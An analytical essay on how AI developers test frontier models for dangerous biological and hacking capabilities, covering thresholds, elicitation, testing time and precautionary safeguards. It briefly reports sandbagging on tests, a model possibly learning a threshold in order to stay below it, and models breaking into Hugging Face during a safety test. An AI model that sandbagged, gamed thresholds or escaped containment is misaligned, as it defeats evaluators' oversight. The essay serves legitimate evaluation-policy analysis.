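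Publishing a threshold is just as useful. In Anthropic's trial of bioweapon planning, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, compared with 25% for people without the model. Anthropic kept its limit of 2.8 times the score without the model, so a reader can work out that the threshold is 70%. The top of the range for Opus 4 is 76%, so this trial could not have ruled out the danger by itself, and Anthropic did not claim that it had. Participants using Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic did judge to be below the threshold, scored 42%, give or take 11 points. The top of that range is 53%, well short of 70%.

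This check does not account for the uncertainty in the 25%, and it does not show whether the participants got as much out of Claude as a determined attacker would. But outsiders could not do the check at all without the threshold.

### The STREAM comparison

In 2025 developers left much out of their reports that was harmless to publish. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist called STREAM. They chose these reports partly because all three were among the most detailed available. STREAM covers the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks, and researchers developed it with experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, or 23 if alternatives such as human and automated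 grading count once.

For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled the disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They left out trials with human participants and open-ended probing by experts, which STREAM does not cover.

Reed and colleagues took the best example of each practice from any of the reports and found that developers had fully met 8 of the 23 criteria, partly met 8 and missed 7. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19. All three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed,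 so these counts reflect their reporting habits and are not evidence that any of them broke a promise.

None of the companies described its elicitation in full. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have feared helping attackers or giving away something commercially valuable, the two reasons Anthropic gives for its redactions. But the researchers counted an element as met if the developer said the detail was too sensitive to publish and an independent party vouched for it. No company satisfied the elicitation criterion, even though this rule would have allowed it to do so without publishing its methods.

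The researchers also found no example questions from the tests. The infohazard argument explains this omission better than it explains the others, though a developer can often publish an example despite the hazard. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published one in 2024 with the sensitive parts removed, and that a single question carries little risk of contamination. Without an example from Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on bioweapons, readers cannot tell whether the questions call for recalling facts or for planning.

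Other gaps had nothing to do with danger. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests but not with human experts, although other researchers had already published expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one test, the model had an advantage because the experts had answered a harder version.

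OpenAI's choice of answer format hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1, on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory work. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation that SecureBio had not yet published, and it disclosed the format it used. But it did not warn readers that an easier format might leave too little room for higher scores to tell the two models apart.

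Reed and colleagues acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. Three reports from one spring are also weak evidence of current practice. The researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and Anthropic's September 2026 card is consistent with that.

### OpenAI's unpublished thresholds

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a developer withholding something harmless. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model further until it reached the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for that level in biology and chemistry and to justify them.

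METR asked because ProtocolQA was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3, a model close to the High threshold, had not beaten the human experts. If a model had to beat experts on all four tests to be rated High, this one result might determine the verdict, but METR could not tell whether OpenAI required that.

OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". It added that ProtocolQA, unlike its other tests, measured an ability to detect errors. METR raised the matter again after OpenAI had published its results, and the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

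The two answers are compatible, since OpenAI's thresholds are only indicative and the final decision rests on judgement. But the mention of safeguards is puzzling, because safeguards can make a dangerous ability harder to misuse but do not change whether the model has it. If they count towards the verdict, a reader who learns that a model is below High cannot tell whether the model is weak or OpenAI trusts its safeguards.

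Pre-registration means fixing the threshold before seeing the result, which stops a company from changing it after a model has crossed it. Outsiders get this assurance only if they know when the company set the threshold and whether it has changed since. A company that registers a new threshold for every model could truthfully call each threshold pre-registered. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed from one release to the next. Because new tests make that difficult, METR suggests a compromise in which developers share any update with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests it applies to.

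Danger to the public is not a plausible reason for OpenAI to have withheld the cut-off scores from METR. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had already given METR a detailed description of the data and tasks used to make a model more dangerous, and transcripts of the resulting model's answers. An attacker would find that material far more useful than a cut-off score. If OpenAI gave a reason for withholding the scores, METR did not report it.

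There are better arguments for keeping a threshold private. A future model trained on text that includes the threshold might learn how badly it must do to stay below it. Publishing the threshold might also tie a company to a test that turns out to be poor. However, the risk of a model gaming the threshold does not justify hiding it from a reviewer bound to secrecy. Reed and colleagues address the second concern by proposing that developers publish in advance a set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, while remaining free to revise their interpretation.

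### When private results support a verdict

A private test can support a conclusion only if the people who reached that conclusion used it. Even then, its value depends on how it is stronger. Harder questions help when models score close to full marks on easier ones, but they don't fix under-elicitation. A model without the right tools will fail the harder questions too, and its low score will look like evidence that it lacks the capability.

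The developer might instead keep the questions the same and elicit the model better. To use invented numbers, it might publish a score of 0.40 on a test with an alert level of 0.70, but privately reach 0.60 with a better scaffold. The model is still below the alert level, so the verdict is sound. The critics are also right, because the published score understates what the model can do by 0.20. Readers see a margin of 0.30 when the developer knows it is 0.10, and anyone using the published score to plan for the next model will overestimate how much time they have.

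If the superior scaffold had also produced 0.40, the developer would have good evidence that its ordinary elicitation was adequate, and good reason to publish the second score. Whether or not the two scores match, the developer can publish the result without revealing how the scaffold works.

A private test would probably also consist of proxy tasks. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave the use of proxies as one reason why even strong scores are hard to translate into real help for an attacker. A secret test can use more realistic proxies than a public one, but someone still has to explain what the results imply about the real danger, and that explanation can usually be published safely.

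A developer that relies on private evidence could at least say which ability it tested, how many attempts the model had, whether the result was below the threshold and who outside the company has seen the evidence. Outside review matters because private evidence sometimes doesn't adequately support the developer's conclusion. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the February risk report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed with that conclusion, but only because of later evidence.

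## The reply that fuller testing takes too much time and money

Almost everything the critics have asked for, including outside review, takes staff time. Developers reply that they cannot run every possible test before every release.

Elicitation can be especially slow and expensive because it has no clear end point. OpenAI advises customers who want better results from a model to write tests, try prompts, fine-tune the model if that seems useful, then keep testing and adjusting the prompts or training data. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities follows much the same process, and can never tell from a score that the model couldn't do better. Someone has to decide when to stop, and a company with a release date will base that decision partly on cost.

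### Where the time and money go

The scarcest resource in biology testing is probably people. For one of o3's biology tests, OpenAI wrote the questions and grading rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens. For another, it had 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience answer its questions, to compare the model with experts. A company can't quickly find many more such people, whatever it pays.

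Hacking tests get more expensive as models improve. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing. Stronger hacking tests also need stronger containment. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

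Extra effort may also bring diminishing returns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who led work on dangerous capability tests there, recalled in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that GPT-3.5 sometimes failed tests only because it misplaced brackets in a data format. Simple software can fix that kind of failure, but later improvements are likely to cost more and help less. Repeated attempts also add less and less if the model already succeeds fairly often. At a 20% success rate per try, going from ten tries to thirty can add only 11 percentage points to the chance of at least one success.

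At a 1% success rate, though, the same twenty extra tries raise that chance from 10% to 26%. Extra attempts therefore still help when an ability rarely shows up, which is when an evaluator most needs to notice it. A new technique can also produce a sudden gain, as it did when Project Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo a better scaffold.

Automation is a better argument for short tests. OpenAI used an earlier model, o1-preview, to grade o3's long biology answers, after checking o1-preview's grades against a biosecurity expert's. Once such a grader works, testing another version of the model takes computing time but hardly any expert time. OpenAI explained in the April 2025 revision of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, that it was releasing better models more often than ever. It therefore wanted "scalable" evaluations suited to a faster pace, along with "periodic deeper dives" to validate them.

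This plan is sensible because an occasional deep dive can show how much the cheaper tests underestimate a model's capabilities, and OpenAI can allow for that gap until the next deep dive. But the allowance becomes outdated when a new model responds differently to tools or extra training, and outsiders can use it only if OpenAI publishes it.

### What task-specific fine-tuning requires

Critics most often ask for task-specific fine-tuning, which is also among the more laborious kinds of elicitation. To do it properly, a developer has to go through several stages:

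1. Evaluators choose a dangerous ability and set aside test questions that will not appear in the training data. Otherwise the model may simply memorise the answers.
2. Specialists collect or write examples of the task done well. In virology, this means assembling technical material and having someone qualified check it.
3. Engineers train a copy of the model on the examples, usually several times with different settings, and also train it not to refuse.
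4. Evaluators give the copy suitable tools and run the test. Experts grade the answers, or a model does so after experts have checked its grading.
5. The team studies the failures, improves the data or the training, and tries again.

The company must also guard the resulting copy closely, since it is more dangerous than the model on sale.

Developers have published very little about what this testing costs. People familiar with such tests told the Financial Times that the costs were "hefty" and included outside experts, special data sets, engineers and computing power, but the newspaper gave no figures.

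OpenAI's commercial work gives a rough idea of how much data and time it takes to customize a model. For Harvey, a company that makes legal software, OpenAI built a custom model using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Fine-tuning GPT-4 for the Korean phone company SK Telecom took OpenAI and its customer several weeks. But when OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o, it told developers that they could get strong results with very little data. None of this work tested for dangerous capabilities, and the amounts vary too widely to support a precise estimate.

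Computing power is probably the smaller part of the cost of fuller testing. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. At that rate, it would add less than $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Several weeks of specialists' time is a more serious obstacle when a company plans to release the model in days.

But much of the work can be reused. A virology data set made for one model can help train the next, although engineers may have to adapt it for a model that reasons at length before answering. Developers could also share the expense. Adler complained to Cognitive Revolution that companies duplicated one another's work on evaluations, and said he would be surprised if carmakers each built very different crash tests from scratch. He recommended keeping the task separate from the tools and prompts used to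 attempt it, so that evaluators can upgrade these or switch models without rebuilding the test.

Cost does not explain every omitted test. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Adler (2025) discussed sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic had published free tests for it in 2023, but OpenAI had not run them on ChatGPT. Adler ran them himself in about an hour, for about 20 cents. These tests measure behaviour and need little elicitation, so their low cost does not show that fine-tuning is cheap.

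### The testing-time dispute of April 2025

The argument about cost became public when Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, which draws on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, and they blamed competitive pressure.

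The article also reported that OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to test for misuse, but had fine-tuned only an older, less capable one. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the o3-mini safety report gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o on one biological task, but none for newer models.

OpenAI replied that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. It said there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning. It also said it was confident that its methods were the best it could do and that its reports described them openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

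The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates how much testing OpenAI had cut. According to Adler, who led work on GPT-4's deployment, OpenAI held the model back from the first version of ChatGPT because its preparations and safeguards were not ready, so some of the six months went to building safeguards. Also, not every tester of o3 had less than a week. METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days.

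Still, a person who had tested GPT-4 said in the Financial Times article that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, which counts against OpenAI's reply. Automation lets a company repeat known tests quickly, but it doesn't do much to reveal a danger that nobody has yet written a test for. People who have time to explore a model are more likely to find such a danger.

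The lack of an agreed recipe is a weaker defence. Without one, developers can be expected to fine-tune their models in different ways and get results that are hard to compare. But that does not justify leaving out the newest models, since OpenAI had evidently found some recipe it could use on GPT-4o.

Testers were still short of time in July 2026, when some told Axios that they had days instead of weeks to study a model. Outside researchers often shared a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage cap. The developer could raise the cap, which would take some computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that testers depend on companies for voluntary access and so "have to stay on their good side". Outside testers' shortage of time is therefore partly the developer's choice.

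Outsiders also can't easily do the missing fine-tuning themselves. They need the developer's help to fine-tune a model whose weights they don't have, and OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. Later in 2025, OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but it told METR to limit its advice to changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days with data it could obtain.

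### The promise to test fine-tuned models

OpenAI faced this criticism partly because it had promised more than its competitors. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it committed to testing for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, using versions of the model fine-tuned for those capabilities.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler called this commitment the strongest vision for safety testing. He wrote that only OpenAI had adopted it, but he found limited public evidence that the company was following through. He thought all leading developers should test task-specific versions of their models, because otherwise they would underestimate how dangerous the models could become.

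Adler accepted that some companies might be unwilling or unable to go that far, and argued for intermediate improvements. In an exchange with a reader, he wrote that companies sometimes already have specialised versions of a model for internal use and do not appear to test those either. Testing an existing version would be inexpensive because it would avoid most of the data collection and training, though it would help only if the specialism was relevant to a danger.

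Another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, commented that postponing the expensive part had been the plan since 2022. He had told colleagues then that dangerous capability tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. The colleagues had agreed to include it eventually and use weaker techniques in the meantime. Almost three years later, fine-tuning was still not the norm. "Worse than useless" seems too harsh, since a weak test can still detect danger and can be enough for a model with a large safety margin. But Kokotajlo's account shows how easily a temporary saving becomes permanent when nobody sets a date or capability level for ending it.

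OpenAI revised the framework within days of the Financial Times article. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report Adler's objection that the new version no longer required OpenAI to test fine-tuned models for danger. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Overall, though, he was glad it had updated the document, and he noted that nobody had strictly required it to.

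The revision did not end all extra training for tests. OpenAI tested o3 with what it called custom post-training, for example to make a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. Such a version prevents refusals from hiding an ability the model already has, while task-specific fine-tuning also tries to strengthen the ability, as a capable attacker with access to the weights might. The revised policy brought OpenAI's commitments closer to its practice by lowering them. The worst case remained as uncertain as before.

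### A minimum testing period

Adler attributed thin testing to competition. A company that takes its time may lose customers to a faster one, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to be careful. On 16 April 2025 he published a proposal for a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models. He told Cognitive Revolution that it would set a minimum for the time, people and computing power that go into testing, and for the threat models and methods that the tests cover. If every company has to meet that minimum, none falls behind its competitors by doing so. Adler called the idea "far from a panacea". In September he suggested to Frazier a norm of waiting at least a few weeks, because some worthwhile tests take that long.

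With only a minimum testing time, a company could comply by running its automated tests on the first day and leaving the model idle until the period ended. This is presumably why Adler also wanted minimums for staff, computing power and methods.

The proposal also focuses largely on public release, but a model can do harm earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends earlier testing and better forecasting instead of more testing just before release. At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely inside the company. Adler acknowledged the problem in *Scaling Laws*, warning that strict requirements before release could lead companies to delay both the tests and the release while using the model internally.

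Delaying a release has drawbacks. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between a company's internal and public models gives society less chance to understand and respond to the technology, and concentrates power in the company. Delay also holds up useful applications, including safety research. These are good objections to holding back a finished model for months, but weaker ones to holding it back for a few weeks, and they hardly apply to a rule that companies put a minimum amount of effort into testing during training.

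### Checkpoints and proxies

Testing during training saves time, but the company may then release a model that differs from the one it tested. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before development ends, and then improved them. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

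In the system card for o3, OpenAI described a reasonable compromise. It ran tests throughout training and on intermediate versions, then ran a final automated set on the candidates for release. Outside testers received both early checkpoints and the final candidates, though METR tested earlier checkpoints. If the automated scores barely change between a checkpoint and the final model, the results of the slower tests probably still apply. Readers could check this if OpenAI published both sets of scores.

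OpenAI used a similar argument for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 Pro is the standard reasoning model with a setting that uses parallel computing to pursue several lines of reasoning on a question at once. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that its safety results for the standard model were "strong proxies" for the Pro version, and that it had therefore not rerun those evaluations.

OpenAI made an exception for biology, where it tested the Pro setting because parallel computing can raise scores and the standard model was near the High threshold. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, since a small increase matters most near a threshold. But the effect of parallel computing on scores also shows the limits of the general rule. The standard model may well be a good guide to whether the Pro version refuses harmful requests and still be a poor guide to how well it solves hard problems.

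OpenAI at least disclosed what it had skipped. When it released o3-pro without a separate system card earlier that year, Miles Brundage, who had led its work on preparing for human-level AI, wrote that if OpenAI had left out a full assessment because it expected similar results and wanted to spend the time on other launches, it should just say so. OpenAI did that in the GPT-5 card. A developer could go further by running a few tests in both settings and publishing the difference, much as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it gave Mythos 5.1 more time and tokens on the RNA task.

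### What a short test can support

Even when a developer ran few tests because it lacked time, the results are no more conclusive. In the o3 system card, OpenAI called its scores a "lower bound" on what the model could do and noted that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more capability. It also concluded that o3 was below the High threshold. A lower bound supports that conclusion only with a further argument that better elicitation would not take the model over the threshold.

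Chance alone leaves a good deal of uncertainty after a short test. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The last column of the table shows what an attacker with 12 attempts might achieve at that rate.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 12 |
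|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 89% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 11% |

OpenAI gave o3 30 attempts in each set-up at breaking into a simulated online shop, and the model never succeeded without being given part of the solution. Those failures alone don't rule out a success rate as high as 9.5%. The true rate was probably much lower, because OpenAI also tracked intermediate steps and found that its models did not get very far unaided. Ruling out rates above 1% would take ten times as many runs, so the partial results were much cheaper evidence.

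More runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the model needs, 300 failures will be as misleading as 30. A developer without time to try better tools or fine-tuning can still list what it left out, estimate how much those methods might raise the score, and base its verdict on the upper end of that estimate. OpenAI's framework already includes a similar option for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If evaluators cannot overcome it, they may use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. OpenAI could treat missing elicitation the same way.

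Adler compared inadequate AI testing to crash-testing a car at 10 miles per hour when the standard test is 35. The carmaker may have a good reason for not running the faster test, but it still knows only that the car survives at 10. An AI developer can pay for the harder test, or admit that it cannot rule out the danger and protect the model accordingly.

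## The reply that precautionary safeguards make the exact verdict less important

Between May and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that they protected as though it were dangerous, without having established that it was. Such precautionary safeguards make the charge of under-elicitation much less serious. A weak test may lead a developer to underestimate a model, but the mistake does little harm if the same protections against misuse apply regardless of the result.

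Some simple arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the danger threshold, *H* the harm to expect from releasing a dangerous model unprotected, *e* the share of that harm the safeguards prevent, and *C* the cost of running them. The safeguards are worth having if *peH* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*eH*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 100 times *C* and the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm. The developer should then switch them on whenever *p* is above 1.25%. A company that puts the probability at 10% and a critic who puts it at 90% should make the same choice, so they don't have to settle their argument about elicitation first.

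The harm that gets past the safeguards, *p*(1 − *e*)*H*, still depends on *p*. In the example, it is twice the cost of the safeguards if the company is right and 18 times that cost if the critic is right. Precaution can therefore settle whether to switch the safeguards on without settling whether they are strong enough or whether the company should release the model at all.

### Two releases without proof

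Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks for weapons development, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic was no longer confident that Opus 4 could do without the safeguards, but it had not determined that the model needed them.

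Anthropic explained when it announced the decision that its policy requires stronger safeguards if a model has reached a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, so an inconclusive test leads to more protection.

Anthropic wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary and to start finding their faults early. It also observed that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Precautionary safeguards are a good answer to that problem because they let the company release the model and keep testing it. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to the weaker safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

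The most important new protection was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and added more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over it. This reasoning addresses a weakness in judging models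 one at a time, since a company that asks only whether the latest model is much better than the last may never act.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions, and it scored below the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. But it correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

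SecureBio, an external tester, had started testing the agent on two private benchmarks when the product apparently changed. The agent stopped working through long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. If OpenAI had relied on those scores for a rule-out, critics could have cited them as a clear example of under-elicitation, but the fault did not affect the safeguards, which were precautionary.

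OpenAI took the same approach to the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August 2025, again saying that it had no definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists the willingness to act without such evidence among the practices that other developers should copy.

### The evidence nine months later

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, wrote in February of that year, more than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He wrote that Anthropic had made a considerable effort to find out, including a well-resourced randomized trial whose results were still to come.

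Six days earlier, the research organisation Active Site had released a trial that seems to fit this description. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Karnofsky did not name the trial he had in mind. He may have meant this one and written before it appeared, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped fund it. But he may equally have meant another, and his description of the results as forthcoming is slight evidence that he did.

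Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

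Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant. In cell culture, the easiest of the three, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

With only nine successes in total, the main result cannot rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit that most people would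 find worrying.

The trial could also be accused of under-elicitation. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, though photographs might have helped with troubleshooting, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants had four hours of training in using AI. Real novices may be just as clumsy, in which case the low success rate is a fair measure of the danger they pose. But a patient attacker could learn from others or use tools that someone later builds for the purpose. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

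Novices did much better on biology tasks they could complete at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that people using AI outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes experts as well. The two studies are compatible if practical laboratory skill is the harder obstacle, but anyone setting a single danger threshold has to decide how much weight to give each.

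Even a very accurate capability score would leave a good deal of disagreement about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey about the Active Site trial. Forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high.

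In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers concluded from the experience that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Good safeguards take months to develop. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. A company that waits for this kind of proof will always get results for models it has already replaced.

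But the essay's proposal to run such trials about twice a year, independently of releases, means that a developer may release a model before learning the results. This is acceptable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer can tighten safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one whose weights anybody can download.

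### How the exception became the rule

By February 2026 Anthropic had a standing rule that required ASL-3 safeguards for any model whose general capabilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4, as measured by automated tests. The rule covered Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic reserved its expensive trials with human participants for weaker models, where the results could still change the level of protection.

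This is a sensible way to use limited testing resources, and it makes the verdict less sensitive to poor elicitation. If Anthropic's tests understate two models' capabilities by about the same amount, they will still rank the models correctly. The comparison goes wrong only if one model gains much more than the other from better tools or prompts.

This approach also left Anthropic knowing less about what its strongest models could do. Its February risk report had no result from the bioweapon-planning trial for Opus 4.6, so it gave the result for Opus 4, a model nine months older. Anthropic acknowledged significant uncertainty about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors, partly because experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters. Precautionary safeguards give the company less reason to resolve that uncertainty, but it will need the answer at the higher threshold for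 novel weapons.

Anthropic later went somewhat further. It was acting in August 2026 as though its models had crossed the threshold for significantly helping people who want chemical or biological weapons, according to the investment platform Webull. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way in September. Its pairing of the safeguarded Claude Fable with Claude Mythos also fits this approach.

### Models and dangers on the other side of the line

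Developers apply precautionary safeguards only when a test result raises concern. An inconclusive score can do so, but a test that badly under-elicits a model may produce a low score that looks conclusive. The critics' objection therefore still applies in full to any model that a developer judges to be below the capability threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, but under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. It may well have been right to judge Sonnet 4 below the threshold, since participants using the model fell far short of the limit in the planning trial. But Sonnet 4 was released without the new classifiers because of that judgement.

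Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model that also had ASL-2 safeguards, had a narrower margin on one test. On a long virology task, its best of five attempts scored 0.76, against a threshold of 0.8. Elicitation that raised the score by 0.04 would have taken it to the threshold. On a second virology task, the ASL-2 result that Anthropic reported was 0.635, much further from the threshold, and no single test determined the verdict. Still, extra elicitation matters more for a model like Haiku than for one that already has the stronger safeguards.

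A safeguard against one kind of danger also does not show that weak testing for another is harmless. Anthropic's threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company at first aimed its new classifiers only at biological ones. It started there because biological weapons can cause a pandemic and depend heavily on knowledge.

ChatGPT agent is the clearest case, because OpenAI treated the same model differently in two areas. In biology, it applied the safeguards for High capability without proof that the agent had reached that level. In hacking, it concluded that the agent was below High from scores it called likely lower bounds. The same shortfall in testing could therefore make no difference in biology, where the safeguards already applied, but change the verdict in hacking.

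### Matching the safeguards to the danger

A developer that adopts safeguards as a precaution still has to decide how strong they should be. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards mainly to stop individuals and small groups with basic technical training. When it activated them for Opus 4, it also had to determine that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. Under-elicitation could affect that determination just as it could have affected a decision that the model did not need ASL-3.

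Anthropic made a similar assumption about theft. Its security standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. The reason it gives is that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. So the strength of the locks depends partly on what tests say about the model behind them. (It must also depend on what a company can achieve, because keeping out a determined state is extremely difficult.)

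The classifiers' design also depends on an assumption about capability. Some methods of bypassing a model's safeguards make its answers worse, and Anthropic argued that an attacker would gain little from a badly degraded model. This is reasonable for a model only just capable enough to be dangerous, but a much more capable one might still be useful to an attacker after being degraded. The developer needs at least a rough estimate of the model's full ability to know which case applies.

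Anthropic's view of what its safeguards had to cover changed within about a year. In a September 2026 report on misuse, quoted by the American radio station WDBO, the company said that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it had aimed their safeguards mostly at novices. It said the evidence was "no longer certain" for its current models.

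Anthropic had protected these same models as a precaution, so its caution about novices accompanied a confident verdict about experts. In 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards more broadly. Its formal threshold concerned novices, but experts who helped it map possible attacks had also worried about direct help to specialists, and OpenAI took measures against that before launch. Broader safeguards give more protection if the capability estimate is wrong, but they also block more specialists with good reasons to ask.

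### People and copies outside the safeguards

Some legitimate users need the information that classifiers block. A vaccine researcher may ask nearly the same questions as someone making a weapon, so developers have given certain customers fewer restrictions. OpenAI planned to let vetted organisations get detailed answers about research that could have both legitimate and weapons uses, while still blocking direct help with weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers. It also offered models without required classifiers to US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred other people had exemptions.

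Vetting is a real safeguard, and Anthropic tightened it in November 2025 by exempting individual employees of large organisations rather than everyone in them. But exempt users can use the model without the classifiers. If one of them is malicious, or someone steals their access, the harm depends on what the model can actually do.

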